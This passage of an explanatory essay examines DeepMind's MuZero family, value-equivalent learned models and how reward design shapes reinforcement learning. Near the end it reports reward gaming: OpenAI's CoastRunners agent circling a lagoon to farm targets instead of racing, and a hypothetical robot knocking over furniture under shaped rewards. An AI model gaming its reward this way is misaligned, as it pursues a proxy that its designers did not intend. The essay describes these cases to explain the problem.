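DeepMind announced that MuZero had mastered its games "without rules", and some computer-chess enthusiasts objected. One poster in the TalkChess forum thread *New DeepMind paper* argued that MuZero "does get game rules, but in a different form", since it is given the legal moves at the root of each search. MuZero is also told when a game is over and who won.

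MuZero had no rules it could apply to positions that had not occurred. AlphaZero's search could get the exact result of any move from any imagined position. MuZero could get exact results only for moves it played in the real game.

A beginner who learns chess from a phone app is in much the same situation as MuZero. The app greys out illegal moves, moves the pieces and announces checkmate. The beginner never reads the rules, but they are programmed into the app. To think three moves ahead, the beginner has to predict what the app would do, as MuZero does with its dynamics function.

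The objection is stronger for chess than for Go. Almost any empty point is a legal move in Go, so the list adds little to what the board already shows. In chess, when a king is in check, the list contains only moves that end the check, which gives MuZero some information about how the opposing pieces attack without explaining it. But MuZero receives the list only for the real position, not for the positions it considers during its search.

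"Without rules" fairly describes MuZero's planning but is misleading about its training, in which the rules still ran the practice games and decided who won. The result therefore undermines the look-ahead claim for these games, but not the simulation claim or the scoring claim. Later programs tested whether MuZero's method could work with less help from the rules.

### Too many actions to list

MuZero's search keeps a prior probability for every possible action, which is impossible when there are infinitely many, as with the angles of a robot's joints. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which samples a small number of actions at each new point in the search tree and searches only those.

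The sampling needs a correction. The program usually draws actions according to the network's policy, so an action with a high probability is more likely to come up. If the search then also gave it a high prior, its probability would count twice. Sampled MuZero therefore uses a prior proportional to

(β̂ / β) · π

where π is the network's probability for the action, β is the probability of drawing it, and β̂ is its share of the actual draws. If the program draws straight from the policy, β equals π and the two cancel, leaving β̂. An action that comes up in 5 of 20 draws gets a prior of 0.25. Hubert and colleagues prove that with more and more draws, the improved policy approaches the one that a search over every action would give.

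In practice the number of sampled moves can be small. Go has 362 possible moves, counting the pass, and a program that sampled 50 of them came close to one that considered them all. In Ms. Pac-Man, 3 samples out of 18 actions were nearly enough, though 2 were not. Sampled MuZero also learned to run a simulated human body with 21 separate controls, even when its only input was camera images. On another body with 56 controls, it beat earlier results with less than a tenth of the practice.

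These tasks remove several items in the table. They have no board or opponent, and the agent doesn't need a list of legal moves because it can try any joint movement within range. Hubert and colleagues also tested Sampled MuZero on control tasks with added delays, noise and missing information. It scored 289 on the easy version of the humanoid task, against 103 for the next best program. On the hard version, every program scored below 2, so they were still far from robust to real-world conditions.

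### Chance and opponents

The original MuZero's dynamics function predicts a single next state for each move. In a dice game, MuZero can therefore learn a move's average value across the possible rolls, but it can't plan a different reply to each roll.

Planning with such averages can also cause a less obvious error. Suppose a box is equally likely to contain a prize or a trap, and a player who opens it sees which before deciding whether to reach in. In recorded games, competent players reach in only when there is a prize. A model that predicts value from the sequence of actions alone will learn that opening the box and reaching in always wins the prize, so it will overrate opening the box. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this kind of error in MuZero. It found that MuZero still did surprisingly well in random environments, partly because its policy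 network steers the search away from misleading branches when the action leading to them is not the most probable.

Stochastic MuZero models chance directly, as Julian Schrittwieser explains in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022), a post named after the paper it describes. At each step, the model first predicts the afterstate, which in backgammon is the board after a player has moved but before the next roll. It then predicts the probability of each chance outcome and the state that outcome would lead to. The search chooses actions using MuZero's usual score and samples chance outcomes from the predicted probabilities.

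The program learns the possible chance outcomes without being given them. During training, another network takes what happened next as input and assigns it one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict those codes. In backgammon, the trained model used 21 codes, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, which has no chance element, it used only one code and played as well as standard MuZero.

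Stochastic MuZero beat the top setting of GNUbg, a strong backgammon program, while searching far fewer positions. Schrittwieser writes that in 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, it also outperformed the best earlier programs, which had used the game's simulator. But *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) gives its average score as about 510,000 points and calls that comparable to other learning programs. Even a tie would count against the look-ahead claim, since Stochastic MuZero had no simulator to plan with.

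The same idea can remove the built-in opponent. The program in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) treats the other chess player as part of an unpredictable environment, so an opposing move follows its own like a roll of the dice. It did significantly better than a version of MuZero that learned from recordings under the same conditions. This suggests that building in turn-taking and opposing interests is convenient but not necessary.

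### Learning from recordings

MuZero Unplugged, the version that learns only from recorded play, also needs no restarts or simulator during training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on 200 million frames from each of 46 Atari games. Its median normalised score was 265%, while a similar network that copied the recorded actions got 54%. It therefore learned to play better than the recordings, which training on outcomes makes possible according to step 2 of the game analogy.

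When learning from recordings, MuZero needed them to cover enough of the game. With 1% of the data, or about nine hours of play, it scored 252 in Breakout, far above the human tester's 30. But in Pong it lost by 16 points on average, not much better than random play, and needed ten times as much data to start winning. In cartpole, which involves swinging up a pole and balancing it on a cart, it had only 40 recorded attempts to learn from. The network overfitted, and its final score was 343, compared with 869 for the best rival program. On harder control tasks with more recordings, it usually outscored its rivals.

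*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) examines where MuZero Unplugged might struggle, including recordings with poor coverage, random environments and limited computing power. It proposes an alternative that drops the tree search from training and uses the learned model to look just one step ahead. On the Atari recordings, this method scored 43% higher than MuZero Unplugged and took 1 hour to reach a level that took MuZero Unplugged 17.8 hours. A large search is apparently not essential for learning from recordings alone, either.

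But the recordings came from an older program that had played in the simulator for 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play. MuZero Unplugged shows that the learner need not do the practising itself, but not that the result was possible without a large amount of easily obtained practice by another program.

### Two hours of play

A direct way to test the importance of plentiful practice is to limit it. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that AlphaZero trained on 21 million games, which would take a professional playing five games a day about 11,500 years. Their program, EfficientZero, is a modified MuZero that trains on 400,000 frames of each game, or about two hours of play. The human testers also had about two hours to get used to each game before their scores counted.

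With two hours of play per game on a standard set of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero reached a mean of 194% and a median of 109% of the human score, and beat the human in 14 games. With the same amount of play, MuZero reached a mean of 56% and a median of 23%. DQN, DeepMind's early Atari program, had needed 500 times as much play to reach a median of 96%.

Ye and colleagues made three changes to MuZero to produce EfficientZero. The most important gave the model an extra training signal from the screens it observed, and without it the median fell to 34%. The second was to predict the total reward over the next few steps, which is easier than predicting each reward separately. If a Pong player stands still while the ball approaches, for example, it's easy to see that a point will be lost soon but hard to say on which frame. Without this change the median was 55%. The third was to rely less on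 old recordings, by using fewer of the rewards that followed from an outdated policy's choices and estimating the rest with a new search. Without it the median was 84%.

The results were uneven. EfficientZero scored 414 in Breakout, where the human got 30, but only 97 in Private Eye, where the human got 69,571. Still, someone could plausibly arrange two hours of practice on a real machine. Ye and colleagues also tested EfficientZero on three simulated control tasks with a similarly small amount of practice, and it roughly matched or beat a strong program that could read the exact positions of the moving parts.

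### Are cheap trials the ingredient that matters?

The scores at different amounts of practice make it less clear that the reward is essential and plentiful practice only a convenience, as EfficientZero might suggest.

| Program | Frames per game | Playing time | Median score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero (2019) | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 2,041% | 57 |
| MuZero (2021 version) | 2 billion | 1.1 years | 1,332% | 57 |
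| MuZero (2021 version) | 200 million | 39 days | 1,006% | 57 |
| MuZero (2021 version) | 20 million | 4 days | 127% | 57 |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | 2 hours | 109% | 26 |

The last row isn't strictly comparable because it uses a smaller set of games that leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, but the pattern is still fairly clear. A program can reach roughly human level with little practice, but the scores that made MuZero famous took months or years of it. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that each equal gain in score required multiplying the amount of data. The game analogy is about surpassing humans, often by a wide margin, and in these experiments most of that margin came from large numbers of easily run trials. The board-game results depend on such trials even more heavily. Ye and colleagues did not test EfficientZero on Go or chess, and MuZero's results there relied on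 self-play using those 1,000 chips.

This matters outside games because, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* notes, real-world trials in robotics and driving can be costly, slow or unsafe. The program can also restart freely during its two hours of Atari, while a robot that falls down the stairs may need a person to pick it up and possibly repair it.

After MuZero, the simulation claim is therefore much stronger than the look-ahead claim, and explaining superhuman play by the reward alone leaves out an important cause. But quick, easy trials are a weaker candidate for the one irreplaceable ingredient. Programs in MuZero's family have cut the amount of practice by a factor of 50,000 while staying near human level, and have learned from another program's practice. Where there is no simulator, an agent can also practise in the real world, however slow or expensive that is, because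 actions there have consequences whether or not anyone has written down the rules.

The world outside games doesn't generally provide a score. MuZero and the related programs, including those that learned from recordings, all received a reward that the game had computed. None of these experiments tried removing the reward, so they don't prove that it is irreplaceable.

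## What the learned model contains and how it depends on the reward

None of those experiments removed the reward, but the theory behind MuZero's model shows fairly clearly how removing it would affect the model.

MuZero's training only requires its hidden states to support good predictions of the value, the policy and the reward, which DeepMind (2020) considers critical to planning. This is a weaker requirement than learning the rules of its games, which people often say MuZero did. The value and the policy in turn depend on the reward.

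### Value equivalence

Researchers call a model of this kind value equivalent. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea an exact definition, using a standard tool called the Bellman operator. Take a policy π and any guess v at what each state is worth. The operator turns the guess into a new one:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

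Here A is the action the policy picks in state s, S′ is the state that follows, and E is the average over everything random. The new value of a state is the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the state that follows.

In the corridor with the charger on square 5, suppose the policy always goes right, the discount is 0.9 and the first guess is 0 everywhere. Applying the operator once gives square 4 a value of 1 and leaves the rest at 0. Applying it again gives square 3 a value of 0.9. After four applications, squares 1 to 4 have their true values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Repeating the operator leads to the policy's true values from any starting guess.

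A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, so it has its own Bellman operator. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions if their Bellman operators give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

A model can be wrong about the environment and still pass this test. Suppose the corridor has a charger at each end, and the robot walks to the nearest one, going right if it starts in the middle. Squares 2 and 4 are then both worth 1, and square 3 is worth 0.9. Suppose also that a faulty model predicts that going right from square 3 leads to square 2. It still gives square 3 the correct value, 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it is equivalent to the real corridor for this policy and its value function. The model is no longer equivalent if we add the policy of always going right. Under that policy, squares 2,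 3 and 4 are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1, but the model gives square 3 a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. Grimm and colleagues prove that only a perfect model can be equivalent for all policies and all functions. But requiring a perfect model would defeat the purpose of value equivalence, which is to spend a network's limited capacity on what planning needs. They also prove that a model with limited capacity, trained in the usual way to predict the next state, can fail to be value equivalent even when it could have represented a value-equivalent model.

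Their follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), loosens the requirement. A properly value-equivalent model has to give every policy in a chosen set its true value in every state, but it doesn't have to give the right one-step result for arbitrary functions. Even when the set contains all policies, many different models usually qualify. Any policy that is optimal in one of these models is also optimal in the real environment.

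For example, suppose a lamp on the corridor wall switches between red and green without affecting the robot or the charger. The original definition, applied to all functions, would require the model to predict the lamp's color correctly, because one possible function is 1 when the lamp is green and 0 when it is red. But if the robot's policies ignore the lamp, their values don't depend on it. A properly value-equivalent model can therefore have the lamp change in any way.

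Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, minimising MuZero's loss also minimises an upper bound on the model's error in proper value equivalence. They used this connection to modify MuZero and got a small but significant improvement on Atari.

### If every reward were zero

If every reward in the environment is 0, then under any policy the value of every state is 0 + γ · 0 + γ² · 0 + … = 0. Any transition model paired with a predicted reward of 0 also gives every policy a value of 0 in every state, so by the definition it is properly value equivalent to the true environment. This includes a model in which the robot moves left when told to go right, and one in which it never moves.

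The same thing would happen in MuZero's own training on an Atari game whose score never changed. The reward targets would all be 0, and the value targets would settle at 0 because they combine zero rewards with a discounted value estimate. If every action has the same Q, the search chooses only by prior and visit count, so the visits end up roughly in proportion to the priors and the network would be trained to reproduce its own policy. Training would therefore barely change a network that gave the same output for every screen.

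A constant reward is no better, because the model can only learn from differences in reward. If an environment never ends and every step gives a reward of 1, every state has value 1/(1 − γ) under every policy.

Board games are a partial exception, because the list of legal moves also teaches the network something. If every game of Go counted as a draw, the policy targets would still rule out illegal moves at every step of the unroll. The hidden state would have to track new stones, and captures that reopen points, to represent which points will be open five moves later. In chess, the list depends on where every piece is and how it moves. MuZero could therefore learn a fair amount about the pieces without any information about what winning is, although it would learn it from something close to random play. Atari provides no such training signal because the joystick actions never change.

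In Atari, then, the score did two jobs. It set the goal, and it was also what made the model correspond to the game. This complicates the idea that MuZero learned the rules and only took the reward from outside, because it learned its substitute for the rules by predicting things that depend on the reward. MuZero still refutes the look-ahead claim for these games, but it did so with the help of the scoring rule. (A model trained to predict the next screen would still have had something to learn.)

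### How much one goal determines

Most games have a reward, but not one rich enough to determine everything in the model. Grimm and colleagues calculated how much freedom a value-equivalent model has left when the reward is known and the environment has a limited number of states and actions.

Take an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, which gives 40 combinations of state and action. For each combination, the model needs the probability of ending up in each of the 10 states. These must add up to 1, so 9 of them are free, and the model has 360 free numbers in all. Now require value equivalence for m independent policies and k independent functions. The number of dimensions left is at most

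|S| (|S||A| − mk)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With m = 4, which is the most that four actions allow, the bound is 10 × (40 − 8) = 320 for two functions and 10 × (40 − 40) = 0 for ten.

This is because four independent policies are enough to separate the effects of the four actions. Each function then gives one equation for each of the 40 combinations, requiring the function's average over the possible next states to be right. Two functions give 80 equations for 400 probabilities, which leaves 320. The bound ignores the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, and including it would usually lower the figure to 280. Ten independent functions give as many equations as there are probabilities, so only the true model is left.

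For a model trained on one goal, the functions that matter are the value functions of the policies the agent has followed. If the agent has followed only one policy, there is one value function, and m and k are both 1. The bound is then 390, which is above the original 360 and so adds no constraint. A direct count gives one equation per state, which still leaves 350 of the 360 dimensions free.

An agent follows many policies as it improves during training, and each can have a different value function. But all of these functions add up the same reward, so if that reward never depends on some feature of the environment, more practice won't necessarily teach the model about that feature. The model can still suit its own goal, because the features the reward leaves unconstrained may not matter for that goal.

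### When costs alone are enough

In one well-understood setting, a single reward can determine the whole model. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, studied a standard problem from control engineering. The state is a list of numbers, such as a position and a velocity, and it changes according to

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise

where u is the control input. The controller sees only noisy measurements of the state. At each step it pays a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and this cost is quadratic in the state and the input.

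The learner isn't given A, B, how the measurements relate to the state, or how the cost depends on the state. It applies random inputs, records one long run, and builds its own hidden state by predicting the total cost over the next few steps. Tian and colleagues analyse two versions. One, like MuZero, learns how the hidden state changes by predicting later costs from predicted states. They prove that with high probability both versions find a nearly optimal controller. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap between its average cost and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the length of the run.

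The most relevant of the proof's technical assumptions here is that the costs must eventually depend on every dimension of the state. Suppose the state consists of a position p and a velocity v, and with no input or noise the next position is 0.9p + v and the next velocity is 0.9v. If the cost is p², the velocity doesn't affect the current cost, but it does affect the next one. The total over two steps is p² + (0.9p + v)², which is zero only if p and v are both zero, so the condition holds. If the cost is v² instead, the total is 1.81v². The position never affects the cost, so the learner can't learn about it from any amount of cost data.

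In general, the condition is that the matrix

Q + AᵀQA + … + (Aᵈ⁻¹)ᵀQAᵈ⁻¹

must be positive in every direction, where Q defines the cost of the state and d is the number of dimensions. If the cost is always zero, so is this matrix, and the condition fails completely, just as value equivalence does with zero reward.

Tian and colleagues also noticed a problem they call coordinate misalignment. A squared cost is the same for a number and its negative, and in several dimensions it can be the same for any rotation of the hidden state. If the learner works out the current state and the next state separately, the two can come out in different orientations.

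For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number z, the cost is z², and the true next state is 0.5z + u, where u is the input. The learner gets the sign wrong and predicts −(0.5z + u). Starting from z = 2 with an input of 1, the true next state is 2 and the prediction is −2. Both have a cost of 4, so comparing the costs one step ahead doesn't reveal the error. With another input of 1, the true state stays at 2, with a cost of 4, but the model predicts −(0.5 × (−2) + 1) = 0, with a cost of 0, so the error appears in the cost two steps ahead.

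To fix this, Tian and colleagues add a step that lines up the predicted states with the states computed from later measurements. They point out that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead. This may partly explain why models trained on five steps did better than those trained on one in DeepMind's 2021 comparison.

Even here, learning from costs is harder than learning from the measurements themselves. Because a cost is only one number per step, the learner needs a longer recording before the guarantee applies, and its errors grow faster with the size of the system. The setting is also easier than MuZero's. The system is linear and stable, and random inputs push it in every direction, whereas MuZero gets its data by trying to play well and so rarely or never encounters many situations.

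### Where the trained models are accurate

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, 30 on a version of the video game Lunar Lander with no randomness, and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the discounted reward that the model predicted for sequences of actions with the discounted reward that each sequence actually earned.

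When the agents followed their own policies, the predictions were very accurate over short horizons, but the errors grew steadily as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training (ten for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five for Breakout). So, strictly speaking, the models weren't value equivalent even for the policies that had produced their data.

The models were less accurate for other policies. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues tested every sequence of eight actions, and in the other two games, every sequence of four. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger its model's error tended to be. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the policies that the same agents adopted later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the errors were large. This limits what planning can achieve, because if the model's estimate for a better policy is wrong, searching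 further with that model won't reveal that the policy is better. Grimm and colleagues had described an extreme case, in which a model is accurate for every deterministic policy except the best one.

He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model to see how much the dynamics function could do by itself. They ran the search both with the policy network's priors and with equal priors for all actions. With equal priors, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but did much worse than the same search with the true simulator, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy network's priors and enough simulations, the search improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by far less than it did with the true simulator. It didn't beat the policy network in Breakout.

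In AlphaZero, the priors save time by directing the search to promising moves. In MuZero, they also keep the search among actions that the agent often takes, where the model is more accurate. He et al. checked this in Cart Pole and found smaller value errors on the lines the search followed with the priors than on those it followed without them.

These results are about the dynamics function, only one part of MuZero. With its value network in place, MuZero played substantially better with planning than without it throughout training. He and colleagues also did not test a board game, where the case for MuZero's model is strongest.

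Guei and colleagues did include board games. They trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. The decoder did not greatly change playing strength. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, the decoded stones were accurate for positions like those in the program's recent games. They stayed clear for the first few imagined moves but were blurry by the twentieth. In the Atari games, the pictures were less accurate from the start, with the ball missing in Breakout and the ghosts blurred in Ms. Pac-Man.

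The difference grew when Guei and colleagues ran the model through whole games, giving it the recorded actions but no new observations. Its predictions stayed fairly close to real play in the board games but drifted from it in Atari, where they matched well only when the model restarted from a real screen five steps earlier.

The decoder complicates the interpretation, because training it also pushes the hidden states to contain a picture. But Guei and colleagues varied the decoder's weight in training. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong at low weights and much better at high ones, while the average score stayed between about 330 and 385 with no clear trend. The program apparently played about as well whether or not the screen could be reconstructed from its hidden states, as we would expect from value equivalence. A ball missing from the picture doesn't prove that the hidden states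 lacked information about it, since the ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly affects the decoder's error. In Go, the boards were clear at every weight, with a few misplaced stones at the lowest ones. Almost any stone can affect who wins or which moves are legal, so containing the whole board helps a model predict these things well.

MuZero's model can reasonably be said to have learned the rules of Go, at least for the kinds of position it meets in its own games. When Guei and colleagues decoded positions from the beginning of training, which the finished program no longer reached, stones appeared where there were none. A person who knows the rules can apply them equally well to positions that would never come up in sensible play.

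### How a flawed model can still help

MuZero's search tolerates many of these errors, partly because it averages over many positions. According to He and colleagues' summary, Hamrick and colleagues found that planning helps MuZero mainly during training, when it produces more informative games and better targets for the policy network to learn from. In most of the tasks they tested, planning during play added little to the trained policy network, even with large searches. Guei and colleagues report that, in the same study, simple, shallow planning often did as well as more complex planning.

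These findings fit MuZero's results on Atari better than its results in Go, where longer searches still made it much stronger. They also help explain how a model that is unreliable away from familiar play can support such strong results. In each round of training, the search only has to improve a little on the policy network's initial output, and the next games then provide data about the situations this leads to. The model can therefore start out inaccurate about the final policy, as long as it becomes accurate during training.

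### Changing the goal

Critics objected as early as 2019 that MuZero's design gives up a textbook advantage of having a model. An agent whose model predicts what will happen can use the same model to plan for a new reward. MuZero can't simply do this, because its dynamics function predicts the old reward and its values and priors are for playing the old game. Its hidden states may also have dropped anything that the old reward didn't depend on. Suppose the charger in the corridor now works only when the lamp is green. A model in which the lamp changes arbitrarily was good enough for perfect planning under the old reward, but is useless for deciding when to arrive under the new one.

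As critics say, MuZero's training doesn't guarantee a reusable model. How reusable the model is in practice depends on the original goal. In the linear setting of Tian and colleagues, the costs depend on every dimension of the state, so the learner recovers every dimension. An engineer who wanted to minimise a different cost could keep the learned dynamics and fit only the new cost.

Go is probably somewhere in between. If the aim were to lose, as in Marcus's example, much of the dynamics function should still be useful, since the hidden states seem to contain the whole board. But the values would have the wrong sign and the priors would favour the wrong moves. Playing to lose would also produce positions MuZero had rarely seen, and the measurements by He and colleagues suggest its model would be least reliable there. MuZero would need a lot of new practice, though perhaps less than a program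 starting from nothing.

The same critics doubted that MuZero had the other textbook advantage of a model, learning from less data. They were only partly right. With 200 million frames per Atari game, Schrittwieser and colleagues report a median score of 731% for MuZero Reanalyze, against 431% for LASER, the best of the model-free programs they compared it with. But the model learns rather slowly from rewards, values and policies alone, and EfficientZero's largest improvement over MuZero at two hours of play came from an extra training signal based on the screens.

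An agent might also acquire a reusable model by training on many goals. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel) proves that any agent that can generalise across a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate the model has to be. This agrees with the count of dimensions, since new goals bring new value functions, and ten independent ones were enough to determine the whole model in the example. Each MuZero agent had a single scoring rule, so its model had to capture only as much of the game as that score required.

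## Where the reward comes from and how it fails

A score can come from outside the agent and still be a poor thing to train on. A useful reward has four properties, and it can have some without the others:

- It is external and fixed if something outside the agent computes it, by a standard the agent can't change.
- It is frequent enough if ordinary play leads to different rewards often enough for the agent to tell good actions from bad ones.
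- It is correct if it ranks outcomes as the designers would.
- It can express the goal if there is any way of attaching numbers to single steps that would lead the agent to do what the designers want.

The result of a Go game has all four properties, so it is easy to treat them as one. The first is the only one that Atari scores have in every game.

| Property | Board-game result | Atari score |
|---|---|---|
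| External and fixed | Yes. The rules decide who won. | Yes. The game's own code adds up the points. |
| Frequent enough | Yes. It comes once per game, but wins and losses are both common. | In most games, though in a few the points are very rare or very late. |
| Correct | Yes, if the aim is to win. | Usually, though some games give more points for odd behaviour than for playing as intended. |
| Able to express the goal | Yes. | Yes, if the goal is a high score. |

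### Six games with rare or late points

Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero scored below the human tester in six Atari games. In all six, points come rarely or long after the actions that earned them.

| Game | When points come | Random play | Human | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | After a long sequence of precise moves | 0 | 4,753 | 0 |
| Venture | Often only after hundreds of actions | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 |
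| Pitfall | Often only after hundreds of actions, with penalties on the way | −229 | 6,464 | 0 |
| Private Eye | Often only after hundreds of actions | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 |
| Skiing | Only at the end of the run | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 |
| Solaris | Long after the actions that earned them | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 |

Montezuma's Revenge is the best-known case. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to reach a key and earn the first points. A program that never reaches the key receives only rewards of 0, from which MuZero's model learns nothing about ladders or keys.

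In Pitfall, random play loses points. MuZero's score of 0 probably means that it learned to avoid the penalties but never found any treasure.

The reward in Skiing fails for another reason. The player has to ski downhill through gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) explains that the only reward is a penalty at the end, proportional to the time taken. A program therefore has to connect a gate missed early on with a slightly larger penalty much later. MuZero did worse than random play, and its discount may explain why. Suppose one run ends after 1,000 decisions with a penalty of 5,000, and a slower run ends after 3,000 decisions with a penalty of 15,000. At the start of the run, MuZero's discount of 0.997 per decision shrinks these penalties to 248 and 2, so the slower run seems much better. A discount of 0.9999 shrinks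 them only to 4,524 and 11,112, so the faster run seems better.

The results fit this explanation. R2D2, the earlier record holder, used the same discount as MuZero and scored about as badly, at −30,022. When Badia and colleagues raised the discount to 0.9999, R2D2 beat the human tester at Skiing, although the same setting made it unstable in other games. The game's score correctly ranked faster runs higher, but the discount changed the objective the program was trained to maximize.

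### What an equal opponent provides

Go's only reward also comes late, after perhaps two hundred moves, but a program that plays itself can still learn from it. One side wins and the other loses even if both play at random, so each game gives the program a good result and a bad one to compare. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and wins and losses stay about equally common. Montezuma's Revenge has no opponent to keep the difficulty at the player's level, so a beginner scores 0 every time.

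Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent whose only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players build up armies on a grid, see only the squares near their own territory, and try to capture each other's general. The practice games lasted about 730 turns on average, and training took seven days on four graphics processors. The agent used no human games and no tree search.

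Over two months on the public ladder, the agent came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Straka and colleagues also tested reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress during the game. After 24 hours of training, agents with shaping were rated 150 Elo higher on average than agents trained only on wins and losses. After 48 hours the gap had fallen to 90, and the best agent without shaping was rated higher than two of the four agents with it. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as many frames as the agents in this comparison, and Straka and colleagues expect that shaping would matter even less at that scale. Frequent rewards sped up learning in this game but weren't necessary for superhuman play.

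However, self-play alone did not make wins frequent enough at the start. The two generals are normally at least 17 steps apart, and random players rarely stumble on the enemy's general. A practice game that reached 2,048 turns ended in a draw, with a reward of 0 for both sides. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages, moving on when the agent won at least 60% of its games against a random player. This isn't needed in Go because the scoring rule produces a winner even if neither player knows how to win.

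The agent also practiced a great deal. The simulator that Straka and colleagues built can run more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor. A rare reward is less of a problem when the agent can play so many games.

### How Agent57 and Go-Explore found rare points

Two programs from 2020 did well in the games where MuZero had failed. Both still aimed for the original game score.

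Agent57, the program that Badia and colleagues describe, adds a bonus for novelty to the score:

r = game score + β × novelty

The novelty term is high when a screen differs from earlier screens in the same run, and higher still if it also differs from those seen so far in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, this rewards the program for climbing down the ladder and exploring before it has scored any points.

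A bonus of this kind can also pull a program away from its goal. Badia and colleagues give the example of an empty room with one coin, where picking up the coin earns 1 point and ends the run. Going straight to the coin is the best way to earn points, but the program collects more novelty bonus if it avoids the coin and visits every other square. Agent57 deals with this by learning 32 policies, each with its own β and discount, and using separate networks to estimate future points and future novelty. Before each run, a selection procedure picks one policy, favouring those that have recently earned the most points. The program can therefore explore a lot early in training, then switch to policies that mostly pursue the score. It can also use a discount of 0.9999 in Skiing without using it in every game.

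Agent57 was the first program to beat the human tester in all 57 games. It passed the human in 51 games after 5 billion frames, but the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. Its successor, MEME, needed far fewer frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports MEME's scores after 200 million and 1 billion frames, compared with 90 billion for Agent57.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) describe a more direct approach, Go-Explore, in *First return, then explore*. They argue that earlier programs explored badly because they forgot how to get back to promising places, or took so many random actions on the way that they never arrived. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, treating screens that look alike when shrunk as the same situation. It repeatedly picks a situation from the archive, returns to it, takes up to 100 mostly random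 actions, and adds anything new. If it finds a better route to an archived situation, such as one with a higher score, it keeps that route instead. Afterwards it trains a network on the best routes, with some randomness added to the game.

The trained networks beat the average human score in all six games that MuZero had failed. They scored 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge, 95,756 in Private Eye and −3,660 in Skiing. In Pitfall they won narrowly, with 6,954 against the human average of 6,463. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, reports that the best previous average in Montezuma's Revenge for programs with novelty bonuses was around 11,500.

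Go-Explore returned to old situations by loading a saved state of the simulator, which is impossible in most real settings. Loading saved states was very useful but not essential. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that had to play its way back to old situations. With some hand-picked information about each game, such as the player's room and position, it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall.

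These programs changed how the agent searches for points, but not what counts as a point. MuZero's failures in the six games are evidence that an external reward isn't sufficient for a given learning method, but they aren't evidence that a program can do without one. (Programs that train on curiosity alone are a separate case.)

### When the score rewards the wrong thing

If a reward is too rare to learn from, designers can add rewards for intermediate steps, but that makes it easier to reward the wrong thing. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to find a coffee machine. The robot may reach the machine too rarely to learn from that reward alone. But if it is rewarded for getting closer, it could end up in a dead end on the other side of a wall, or learn to knock over furniture on the way.

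OpenAI ran into this problem with the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect racing ability. Its agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

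In a post on such cases, DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. Potential-based shaping avoids this. Suppose a robot in the corridor gets 1 extra point for each step towards the charger and loses 1 point for each step away, with no discounting. Going back and forth then earns no extra points overall. The boat could gain points by circling because the targets gave points on each lap and the game took none away when the boat returned to where it had started.

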